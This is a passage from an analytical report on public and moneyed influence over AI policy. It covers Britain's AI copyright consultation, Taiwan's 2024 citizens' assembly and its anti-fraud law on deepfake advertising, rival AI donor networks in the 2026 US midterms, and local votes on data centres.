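The case is good evidence against the claim that technology companies always get their way. Some of the richest companies in the world wanted a copyright exception and had frequent access to ministers, and the government was willing to create one. It backed down after thousands of individual writers, artists and musicians opposed the exception. This suggests that replies to a consultation can change the outcome.

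But those thousands had rich allies. The Motion Picture Association, the Publishers' Association, the News Media Association and UK Music opposed the opt-out. UK Music says its industry generates £8 billion a year. An article in the National Law Review describes "a well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. McCartney could put his case to the BBC, which few of the people who filled in template letters could have done.

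Seen this way, one well-organised industry stopped another from changing the law. That is compatible with the wealthy dominating politics, because both sides had wealthy supporters. The consultation can't settle whether the wealthy dominate, because its respondents selected themselves and it didn't measure what most people in Britain wanted.

It is also hard to say whether the writers would have won without the companies. Organised allies are not enough, since rights holders also took part in drafting the EU's code and its copyright duties still became weaker. One difference is that British creators were defending an existing right, which the government could only weaken by getting a new law through Parliament. They failed when they asked for a new duty of transparency, although the same stars and trade bodies supported them.

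The companies and the creators also had different interests once there was money to share. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the government that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. A Cambridge report by Clementine Collett, as summarised by News Anyway, says a few publishers are reportedly earning millions from AI deals that authors cannot opt out of. Bloomsbury is reportedly offering authors a choice, with a 20% royalty for those who agree.

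In June 2026, 31 groups representing artists, songwriters and managers protested to record labels and music publishers. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against ‘misuse’*, the groups said major companies were telling artists with existing contracts that they would be opted into AI uses by default. The British government had proposed a much similar default for AI developers. A trade body for the record companies replied that its members were fighting to protect artists and make sure they were paid. The dispute suggests that a rule requiring licences protects whoever holds the rights, who may not be the person who made the work.

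Meanwhile, the companies can keep training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy in Britain only if it contained the copyrighted work, and found no evidence that this one did. The law firm Lewis Silkin doesn't expect an appeal ruling before 2027. Until then, a British illustrator whose pictures a company copied in California has little chance of a remedy at home unless she can show that the model contains or reproduces them. Without a transparency law, she may not find out that the company used them.

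## Taiwan's citizens' assembly on deepfake advertising

People chose whether to answer the British consultation, but the organisers of a citizens' assembly pick its members by lot. They give the members information and time to discuss a question, then ask what they recommend. In March 2024 Taiwan held a short online assembly about deceptive uses of AI. Less than four months later, its legislature passed a law that made online platforms answerable for fraudulent advertisements.

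### Selection by lot

Organisers usually invite a large number of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

In the earlier example, musicians were 5% of a town's residents but sent 200 of the 220 replies to a consultation. Suppose the council instead invites 1,000 residents at random, about 50 of whom will be musicians. If 20 of these accept, along with 190 of the other 950, musicians make up nearly a tenth of the volunteers, about twice their share of the town. The council then fills 40 seats by drawing two musicians and 38 others, so musicians hold 5% of the seats, the same as their share of the town.

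The correction works only for traits that the organisers record. If the volunteers are mostly people who already dislike AI, a group with the right number of musicians will still be more hostile to AI than the public is. This risk grows as fewer people accept the invitation.

### An afternoon online

Criminals had been placing social media advertisements in which a famous person, such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, seemed to recommend an investment. Some used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a real person's face or voice. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has described the assembly as a response to these advertisements.

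The assembly's official subject was broader than deepfake advertising, and none of its four topics was specifically about advertising. According to the report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to keep online information accurate and reliable, and whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely.

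The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. On 23 March, 447 people took part. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gives the same number. The ministry selected participants to match the population by sex, age and region, but about 88% had a college education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of the workforce. Organisers also recruited some digital professionals through companies and social networks, and digital professionals filled 12 of the 44 groups. Tang described the participants as statistically the same as the wider public, which overstates how representative they were.

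Participants met in groups of about ten on a Stanford platform that managed speaking time and encouraged quiet members to talk. They had a booklet, reviewed by seven experts, with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos. The groups then put questions to a panel of experts. Everybody answered the same survey before and after the event, a method known as deliberative polling. The participants had one afternoon and rated options the organisers had written, whereas many citizens' assemblies meet for several weekends and write their own recommendations.

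### What participants supported

The survey used a scale from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted scores of 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label or watermark AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously break information standards | 86.9% | −4.9 |
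| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should require the suspension of AI systems that break the standards until they pass review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

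Most of these proposals had the support of more than four in five participants before the discussion, which usually lowered support slightly. An ordinary poll would have given the ministry much the same results, except on the disclosure of algorithms, where support fell from 83% to 56% after discussion. The ministry does not explain the fall, but participants may have worried that disclosure would help criminals evade detection.

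The survey did not settle whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them. About 85% of respondents agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both statements, so supporters of either approach could have claimed their backing.

### What entered the law

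On 17 April Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The ministry published a transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Meta's representative supported labels but argued that AI-generated content is not necessarily harmful, and asked for time to improve detection. Google wanted rules that vary with the risk and the sector, and time for creators to adjust before it imposed penalties. OpenAI's representative warned that anyone can take a screenshot of an AI image to remove the hidden data that identifies it. Tang told them that a coming anti-fraud act "will incorporate some of these measures".

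The Cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, and the legislature passed it on 12 July (Chung 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, describes the platforms' duties in detail.

| Measure | In the assembly's survey | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | For AI-generated content in general | For advertisements showing a person's likeness made with AI |
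| Suspending accounts | For serious breaches of information standards | For publishers of suspected fraudulent advertisements |
| Fines on platforms | For misuse of AI that harms information integrity | For failing to meet anti-fraud duties |
| Disclosing algorithms | Supported by a small majority | Not among the duties |
| Verifying who places and pays for advertisements | Not among the reported questions | Required |
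| Removing suspected fraud within 24 hours of notice | Not among the reported questions | Required |
| Compensating victims | Not among the reported questions | Possible if the platform breaks its duties on fraudulent advertisements |

The three matches are loose, and the strongest duties on platforms do not appear in the survey. Tang later said that participants had discussed digital signatures, liability for investment scams and slowing TikTok's connections if it refused to comply. Some groups may well have raised these ideas themselves. The ministry's list of their main concerns includes how to enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether fines would be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules. But the list does not show how much support there was for the measures Tang mentions.

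Parts of the law also predated the assembly. Taipei Times' *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* describes a similar deadline for fake investment advertisements in the autumn of 2023. The legislature had already passed longer sentences for deepfake fraud, as Shan reported in *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud*. By mid-April 2024, Lo (2024) was welcoming a planned law specifically against fraud. The Cabinet approved its bill less than seven weeks after the assembly, as part of a package that included prison terms and police surveillance. Officials had probably begun drafting it before 23 March.

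The digital ministry had its own reasons to want results, as legislators had complained that it was virtually absent from the fight against fraud. They noted that the government's anti-fraud plan mentioned the interior ministry 127 times and the digital ministry ten times. The digital ministry reproduced the complaint in *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第一季）書面報告* (2024), a progress report on blocking fraud.

So the assembly most likely added support for a law the government already planned. It may have contributed the rule on disclosing deepfakes in advertisements, but confirming that would require comparing the drafts from before and after 23 March. It may also have made the bill easier to pass, since no party had a majority in the legislature. Tang links the deliberation to how quickly legislators acted, but Tang organised the assembly and is not a neutral source. Helping the bill pass would count as influence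 if the law would otherwise have come later or been weaker.

### Fraudulent advertising since the law

The ministry's AI scans found fewer than 1,000 fake celebrity advertisements a week by June 2025, down from more than 30,000 in May 2024, according to Taipei Times (2025). The May 2024 count predates the law, and the duty to verify advertisers took effect only in January 2025, so other measures may explain part of the fall.

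Tang's claim that deepfake advertisements have essentially disappeared from Taiwan is too optimistic. In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta NT$5 million for breaking the rule on disclosing AI-generated images of people in advertisements, and another NT$5 million over its handling of fraudulent advertisements. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within 24 hours, according to UDN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

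Reported telephone and online fraud has also declined overall, with 43% fewer cases and 71% lower losses in July 2026 than in August 2024, according to UDN's *Meta 公布2026上半年在台打詐成果 主動移除台灣逾310萬則詐騙廣告* (2026). The government tightened rules for banks and telephone companies in the same period, so these figures don't show how much of the decline came from the advertising rules. Meta's platforms still accounted for 84% of fraud cases and 86% of losses in police figures for January to April 2026, according to 鍾's *今年詐騙財損已達13億 數發部：Meta已加入打詐「好人隊」* (2026).

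Opposition legislators think the penalties are too light. They put fraud losses over two years at NT$164.3 billion (more than US$5 billion) and the average fine on Meta at NT$31,000 a case, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. Members of the assembly raised the same worry about fines and profits in 2024.

### Whether Meta got its way

Meta had a strong financial reason to avoid verifying advertisers, the main duty in the law. Internal documents obtained by Reuters describe a strategy to put off verification unless new laws forced it, according to Carrier Management (2025). Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. It introduced verification only where the law required it, as in Taiwan, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

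The outcome on advertiser verification went against Meta, one of the world's richest companies. Officials consulted Meta while writing the law, according to Taipei Times (2025), but the law still required it to verify advertisers. This is good evidence against a general claim that the wealthy get their way. But other powerful people also wanted the law. More than 500 people, including legislators and famous businesspeople, used a government app to report that criminals had used their identities. Most of the celebrities among them worked in finance.

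Some of the harm also moved abroad. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reproduces parts of the Reuters report, describes Meta tests in which verification cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the countries that required it. But Meta recovered much of the lost revenue by showing the blocked advertisements elsewhere. If an advertiser whom Meta blocks in Taiwan reaches people in another country instead, Taiwan's law affects them even though they had no say in it.

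### Assemblies without a bill to influence

The Taiwanese assembly had as much influence as it did because a ministry wanted a law and already had one in mind. Legislators also risked little by acting, since most people recognised fraudulent advertisements as harmful and few would defend them. The assembly considered a broad question, but the government took up only the part that fitted a narrow bill.

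The same ministry had asked an even broader question in 2023. Its *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* reports that participants discussed AI's effects on society, including whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that technology frees. That question is arguably more important than how to label advertisements, but it is much harder to turn into a bill. Tang says the workshops still contributed to guiding principles for TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model.

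Belgium convened a panel of 60 residents, chosen by lot, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. They discussed AI over three weekends and made recommendations that politicians were free to ignore. The panel's advice could inform later policy, but it came too late to affect the main terms of the AI Act, which EU negotiators had agreed in December 2023.

A German citizens' assembly on disinformation dealt with a subject closer to Taiwan's. Renkamp, Roch and colleagues (2024) published its report, *Forum against Fakes*, in English in October 2024. Germany's governing coalition collapsed the following month, which left little chance of quick legislation.

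Meta has held its own international forums with Stanford. Its representative told Tang's meeting that people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States had expressed concerns about AI similar to those in Taiwan, and had favoured labels, citations and control over their data. He said Meta also considered labels important. But Meta decided what to do with the answers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their surveys.

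### Objections to assemblies

Taiwan's assembly met online for one afternoon. This avoided most of the travel, accommodation and staff costs of an assembly that meets for several weekends, but it left little time for four complicated topics. Participants answered an average of 3.5 questions correctly in a knowledge quiz before the event and 4.0 after it. A longer assembly might achieve more, but fewer people with jobs and children could attend unless the organisers paid them and provided childcare.

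A government that wants a particular law can choose the assembly's topic, options and experts. In Taiwan, the ministry commissioned the exercise, and the Stanford centre that helped to run it had worked with Meta. Organisers can reduce suspicion by letting opposing sides check the briefing material. Support for most of the duties on platforms fell, which suggests that the discussion was not simply propaganda for regulation. But balanced briefing material cannot make up for leaving out a relevant question. Organisers could have asked participants to rate a proposal to make platforms compensate victims, for example, but the ministry reports no such question.

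Critics also doubt that 400 people can speak for 23 million. For a random sample, statisticians calculate the usual 95% margin of error from the level of support, $p$, and the number of people, $n$:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 85% support among the 436 people in the ministry's analysis, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Doubling the number of participants would reduce it to a little over two, and the size of the country hardly affects it. The low response rate is a more serious problem, because the formula works only if the people who answered the text message resemble those who ignored it.

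The hardest objection to an assembly is that it may be no more than participation washing if the government can ignore it, while binding recommendations would let a few hundred unelected people overrule a parliament. A government can partly answer this by promising beforehand to respond publicly to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects. The Taiwanese ministry promised less. In *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, it called the participants' views "important references" for policy. Nearly four in five participants wanted independent citizens to oversee fact-checking. The Act did not provide for this, and the ministry had not committed to explaining why.

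## Money and votes in the 2026 United States midterm elections

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all regulate AI, and much of the dispute is about which of them should. Taiwan's legislature did not have to settle that question before it could regulate deepfake advertisements. Two rival networks of donors with interests in AI spent more than $100 million before the November 2026 elections to elect politicians who shared their views. Those elections filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

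### State laws and federal preemption

In August 2024, California's legislature passed the first state bill on the safety of frontier AI, though several states had already passed laws on other uses of AI. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how risky their use was. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers.

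New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. State assembly member Alex Bores had sponsored the bill.

Many AI investors and executives want federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state law on the same subject. They argue that differing state rules slow American companies down and help China. Opponents point out that Congress has no frontier safety law to replace the state laws, so preemption could leave the companies with few or no duties.

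The first serious attempt to block state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had put into a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. A president cannot repeal a state law, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers, that same month. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) therefore overstates the order's effect when it says the order "neutered" the states. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that called for federal law to override state AI laws, and a nonprofit tied to one of the donor networks urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams.

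Congress had still not done so when Americans voted in November. Democrats won control of both chambers, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). From January, a bill on AI will normally need a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the signature of a Republican president. Preemption and a national safety law face the same requirements, so the state laws will probably survive for now unless a court strikes them down. The moratorium failed even as part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

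### Leading the Future and Public First

Both networks work mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; its chief executive Dario Amodei; other AI safety donors |
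| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, with states free to regulate unless Congress does so adequately |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Linked nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which had spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator critical of the industry, who lost his seat after Fairshake spent $40 million to help his opponent. The two networks share a strategist,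 as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

Public First followed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Scripps News reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections. The restriction may have made little difference, because a gift that covers lobbying and salaries leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

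It is often hard to see who is paying. Build American AI does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny reported in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

Voters may not notice that an advertisement is connected to AI. In Texas, American Mission praised Chris Gober, a lawyer running for the House, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs in the state, including both Public First arms, hid behind generic names. According to the Los Angeles Times, Leading the Future's strategy was to talk about whatever mattered to voters and leave AI out if necessary.

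### Two sets of totals

According to a post-election Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed had won.

Federal filings show much less. CNBC added up the independent expenditures reported by 20 October, meaning money spent for or against a named candidate without coordinating with a campaign. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives the figures:

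| | Leading the Future | Groups favouring stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | about $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Sum | about $34 million | $39 million |

Some of the gap arises because the figures were compiled at different times. Later press counts put Leading the Future's spending at about $27 million in primaries and $10 million in the general election. The total of $37 million is still $17 million less than Bloomberg's figure. Federal candidate reports also exclude state races, such as the election for governor of Florida, on which the network spent over $2 million. Salaries, polling and payments to other groups could account for much of the rest, but Bloomberg does not break down its total.

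Public First's gap is larger, at $24 million or more, and its total comes from the group itself. It transferred $3 million to a committee supporting the congressional campaign of Wiener, who wrote SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The committee, not Public First, would normally report any advertisements bought with that money. A nonprofit's advertisements about an issue rather than a candidate would not count as independent expenditures either.

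CNBC's amounts in the table add up to $73 million, but CNBC gives the total as $78.5 million. Primaries accounted for 80% of the money if the first total is right, or 74% if the second is.

Fundraising claims are even less reliable. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Tech Influence Watch, a database of political spending by technology donors, lists $75.1 million for Leading the Future's committees. The announced total included commitments, and at least one large donor did not pay in full.

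### What a win rate can show

Most American congressional seats are safe for one party, so a network that backs the favourites will win most of its races whether or not its money has any effect. A record of 41 wins out of 48 seems much better than 10 out of 17, but it does not by itself show that the money had more effect.

Two hypothetical networks show the problem. Network A backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, and its money doesn't change those chances. Network B backs 17 underdogs, and its money raises each one's chance of winning from 40% to 55%.

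| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wins without the money | 43.2 of 48 | 6.8 of 17 |
| Expected wins with the money | 43.2 of 48 | 9.35 of 17 |
| Win rate | 90% | 55% |
| Extra seats won | 0 | 2.55 |

Network A has the better record but no influence on who wins. The real Public First does not necessarily resemble Network B, because a network with no effect might also get 10 wins out of 17 by backing a mixture of safe and risky candidates. To tell whether Public First's money affected the results, a researcher would need to know each candidate's chances without it.

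Fairshake's results in 2026 show how much safe seats can raise a win rate. The network said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts slightly fewer wins, 84 in 92 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. No equally clear breakdown exists for Leading the Future, but its general election money went mostly to safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

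Backing a candidate who is certain to win can still make sense for a donor who wants a grateful legislator. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes it as a way to buy or reward loyalty. If it works, the benefit will appear in how members of Congress vote next year, which the election results don't measure.

### Alex Bores in New York

The biggest contest between the two networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Leading the Future chose Bores, one of several candidates, as its first major target because of the RAISE Act.

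The early attacks were about immigration. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company that had contracts with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Think Big sent voters messages urging them to reject his "hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work with ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was a donor to Leading the Future.

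Think Big spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and three AI-focused PACs on his side spent nearly $19 million combined, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). In June he lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote to his 35%.

Bloomberg suggests that Bores's defeat may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. But his side spent about twice as much and lost, so the result does not show that money decides primaries. The attacks may also have helped Bores by making him the best-known opponent of the AI industry in a crowded field. An advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result in its statement. The attacks could equally have caused his four-point loss, and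 since both sides advertised at the same time, their effects are hard to separate.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Leading the Future kept one sponsor of a state AI law out of Congress, but two others, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, won seats elsewhere with help from Public First. Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator, beat a sitting Republican.

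### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in a competitive general election was Darline Graham, a Republican senator whom Trump had handpicked for the race in South Carolina, a state he won by 18 points in 2024. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that in mid-September the network included her in a $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates in four states. As her lead disappeared, Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, began supporting her too. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the combined spending at $4.8 million, while White and Bloomberg each give about $4.1 million.

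Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for stronger protection of children online and for phone-free schools. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, and Andrews will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than twenty years.

Carson of Public First concluded that supporting data centres "can't help you". One race is weak evidence for that, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that a president's party usually loses seats in midterms and that the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican committee unconnected to AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its biggest races.

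Graham's defeat doesn't show that the money was useless either. Donors sent most of the $4.8 million because she was in trouble, and she might have lost by more without it. Donors also send money to safe candidates because they expect them to win, so the likely result influences the spending in both cases.

### What voters said about AI

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. In other exit polling, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. On the same day, local voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure on them.

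The first number is clear evidence of what voters think about AI, but the second is weaker evidence of why they voted as they did. People are more likely to call an issue important when asked about it directly than when asked to name their own reasons, and someone who calls AI a major factor can vote for either party. Most of those who disliked AI may have meant to vote for the Democrats anyway, because of prices or the war.

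Campaigns evidently thought the issue would win votes. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements attacking technology companies or their influence, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It cites estimates that the 2026 advertisements cost about $60 million, roughly as much as either AI network says it spent or appears to have spent. The group campaigns against large technology companies and published the analysis just before the vote, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the message worked. But candidates usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, and so many campaigns are unlikely to have chosen this one if it had polled badly.

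Some candidates attacked the AI industry and won in 2026, but Democrats won in many places that year, so these wins don't show whether the attacks helped. A researcher could test this by comparing candidates who campaigned on AI with similar candidates in similar districts who did not, but nobody has yet done so.

### Does money work better in primaries?

Leading the Future says its money does the most good in primaries, because it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI policy. There is good reason to expect this, because fewer people vote in primaries, most of the candidates are unfamiliar, and voters usually cannot choose by party when all the candidates belong to the same one. In a safe seat, the primary also effectively decides who goes to Congress, so even a small effect can change the outcome.

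White's *Election results* page, which combines AI and crypto money, shows that donors got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. Their money may not have decided these races, because donors back favourites in primaries too. In the spring Leading the Future announced support for Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both frontrunners endorsed by Trump, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

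AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, as Brown reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (2026). Leading the Future won one of its races there, where it spent over $1.1 million to support Melissa Bean, a former member of Congress.

Close contests are more informative than totals. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary after Public First spent more than $1.6 million to support her. With a margin that small, the money could well have made the difference, but so could anything else that moved a few votes, including the advantages and mistakes of the challenger's side.

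### Fear and blocking

A network can also influence legislators without spending money against them. If a state senator drops an AI bill because she saw what happened to Bores, researchers have no vote or expenditure to count. She is like the professor in Bachrach and Baratz's example who keeps quiet at the faculty meeting. In February, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher rules, said both parties were "scared" the AI industry would repeat what Fairshake had done.

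Most of the visible cases involve politicians who were not deterred. Newsom and Hochul both signed their laws after Leading the Future started, although Hochul changed the RAISE Act, and pressure may have led her to soften it. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He kept defending AI safety rules in public and won his race for the state senate. Bores, Wiener and Rutinel all made their state laws part of their campaigns. However, nobody has a list of the politicians who were deterred.

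The election has probably weakened the threat of pro-AI spending. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters more than that spending. He works for a progressive group and would like this to be true, but the defeats in South Carolina and elsewhere at least give legislators a reason to doubt that opposing the industry ends careers. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate after crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

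The money looks most useful for blocking bills. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one, and a president's veto can stop most bills that pass. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded advocates of regulation that nothing on AI would pass without those 60 votes.

Leading the Future wants a new federal statute because nothing else can preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Senators can block a national safety law on its behalf, but that leaves both state laws in place. Public First's allies can block preemption fairly easily, but they cannot pass the national safeguards they want without a good many Republicans. If neither network gets its law, the states that have already acted benefit most in practice.

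### Candidates and donors who changed their minds

Paying for a politician's advertisements doesn't guarantee the politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. As governor, he will be able to sign such rules into law.

Bloomberg also mentions that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom the network supported heavily, called for "federal guardrails". His case is less clear because the network itself asks for a national framework with guardrails. Whether he and the network disagree depends on how strict the rules would be and whether they would override state law. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Think Big supported with nearly $600,000, took a position close to the network's, but he may have held it before that support.

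Some donors also withdrew. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but after the Bores race OpenAI employees objected strongly and he backed out. In mid-October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

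The protests at OpenAI probably affected the network's budget more than most things its opponents did. Brockman withheld over three times what Leading the Future spent against Bores. But OpenAI's employees are a small and mostly well-paid group, and their success is weak evidence of how much influence anyone outside the company has.

### Wealthy donors on both sides

The losses in November don't fit easily with a simple claim that money decides elections. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, about half of it in Texas, where the Republican he backed for the Senate lost. But the winners were also well funded. Democratic candidates in the competitive Senate races mostly raised and spent more than their opponents, and the businessman Michael Bloomberg gave $116 million to support Democrats.

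The rich disagreed with each other about AI itself. Molly White, the researcher behind Tech Influence Watch, told the public radio station WYSU (2026) that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors" the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be too cynical about donors who sincerely fear the technology, some of whom have no stake in either company. Still, most of the public wanted stricter rules, and so did a frontier AI developer. Public First could match a network of billionaires only because that company and its wealthy allies paid for it.

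This makes it hard to tell whose preferences prevailed. Rutinel's win in Colorado fitted both the majority's view of AI and Anthropic's. In the terms used for the American opinion data, his election and Wiener's show congruence with the majority, but neither shows what would have happened if every large donor had been on the other side. Andrews's race in South Carolina comes closer to such a test, since most of the AI money went to Graham, but the national swing against Republicans makes the result hard to interpret.

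Groups funded by AI money supported both candidates in Florida's 25th district. Think Big spent $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Defending Our Values spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, and another $740,000 against one of Singer's primary rivals. Voters elected Moskowitz, but the two networks had helped to decide who would be on the ballot and how well known the candidates were.

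Both donor networks promote AI but differ over how to regulate it. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. Neither network includes such a pause in its stated aims. Some Democrats campaigned for a pause on building data centres, a question many Americans could vote on directly.

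## Local decisions on data centres

AI companies train and run frontier models in data centres, which are buildings or campuses full of computers. Few people will ever vote on how a model should behave or when a company may release it, but American local governments control much of what people may build in their area. Voters in an Ohio town can ban data centres there, which gives them more power than OpenAI gave the people it surveyed.

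Residents quickly began using this power. In April 2026, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, listed at least five local measures planned for the year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reported that Ballotpedia had counted at least 50 by the day after the November elections.

### How a project gets approved

The order varies, but most large projects go through similar steps.

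| Step | Who decides | The public's formal say |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The developer and local officials | None |
| Land purchase | The owner, which may be a county | None, unless elected officials vote on selling public land |
| Zoning | A planning commission, council or county board | Usually hearings, sometimes a referendum |
| Power contract | The utility and a state regulator | Filings and hearings; in some states, electing the regulators |
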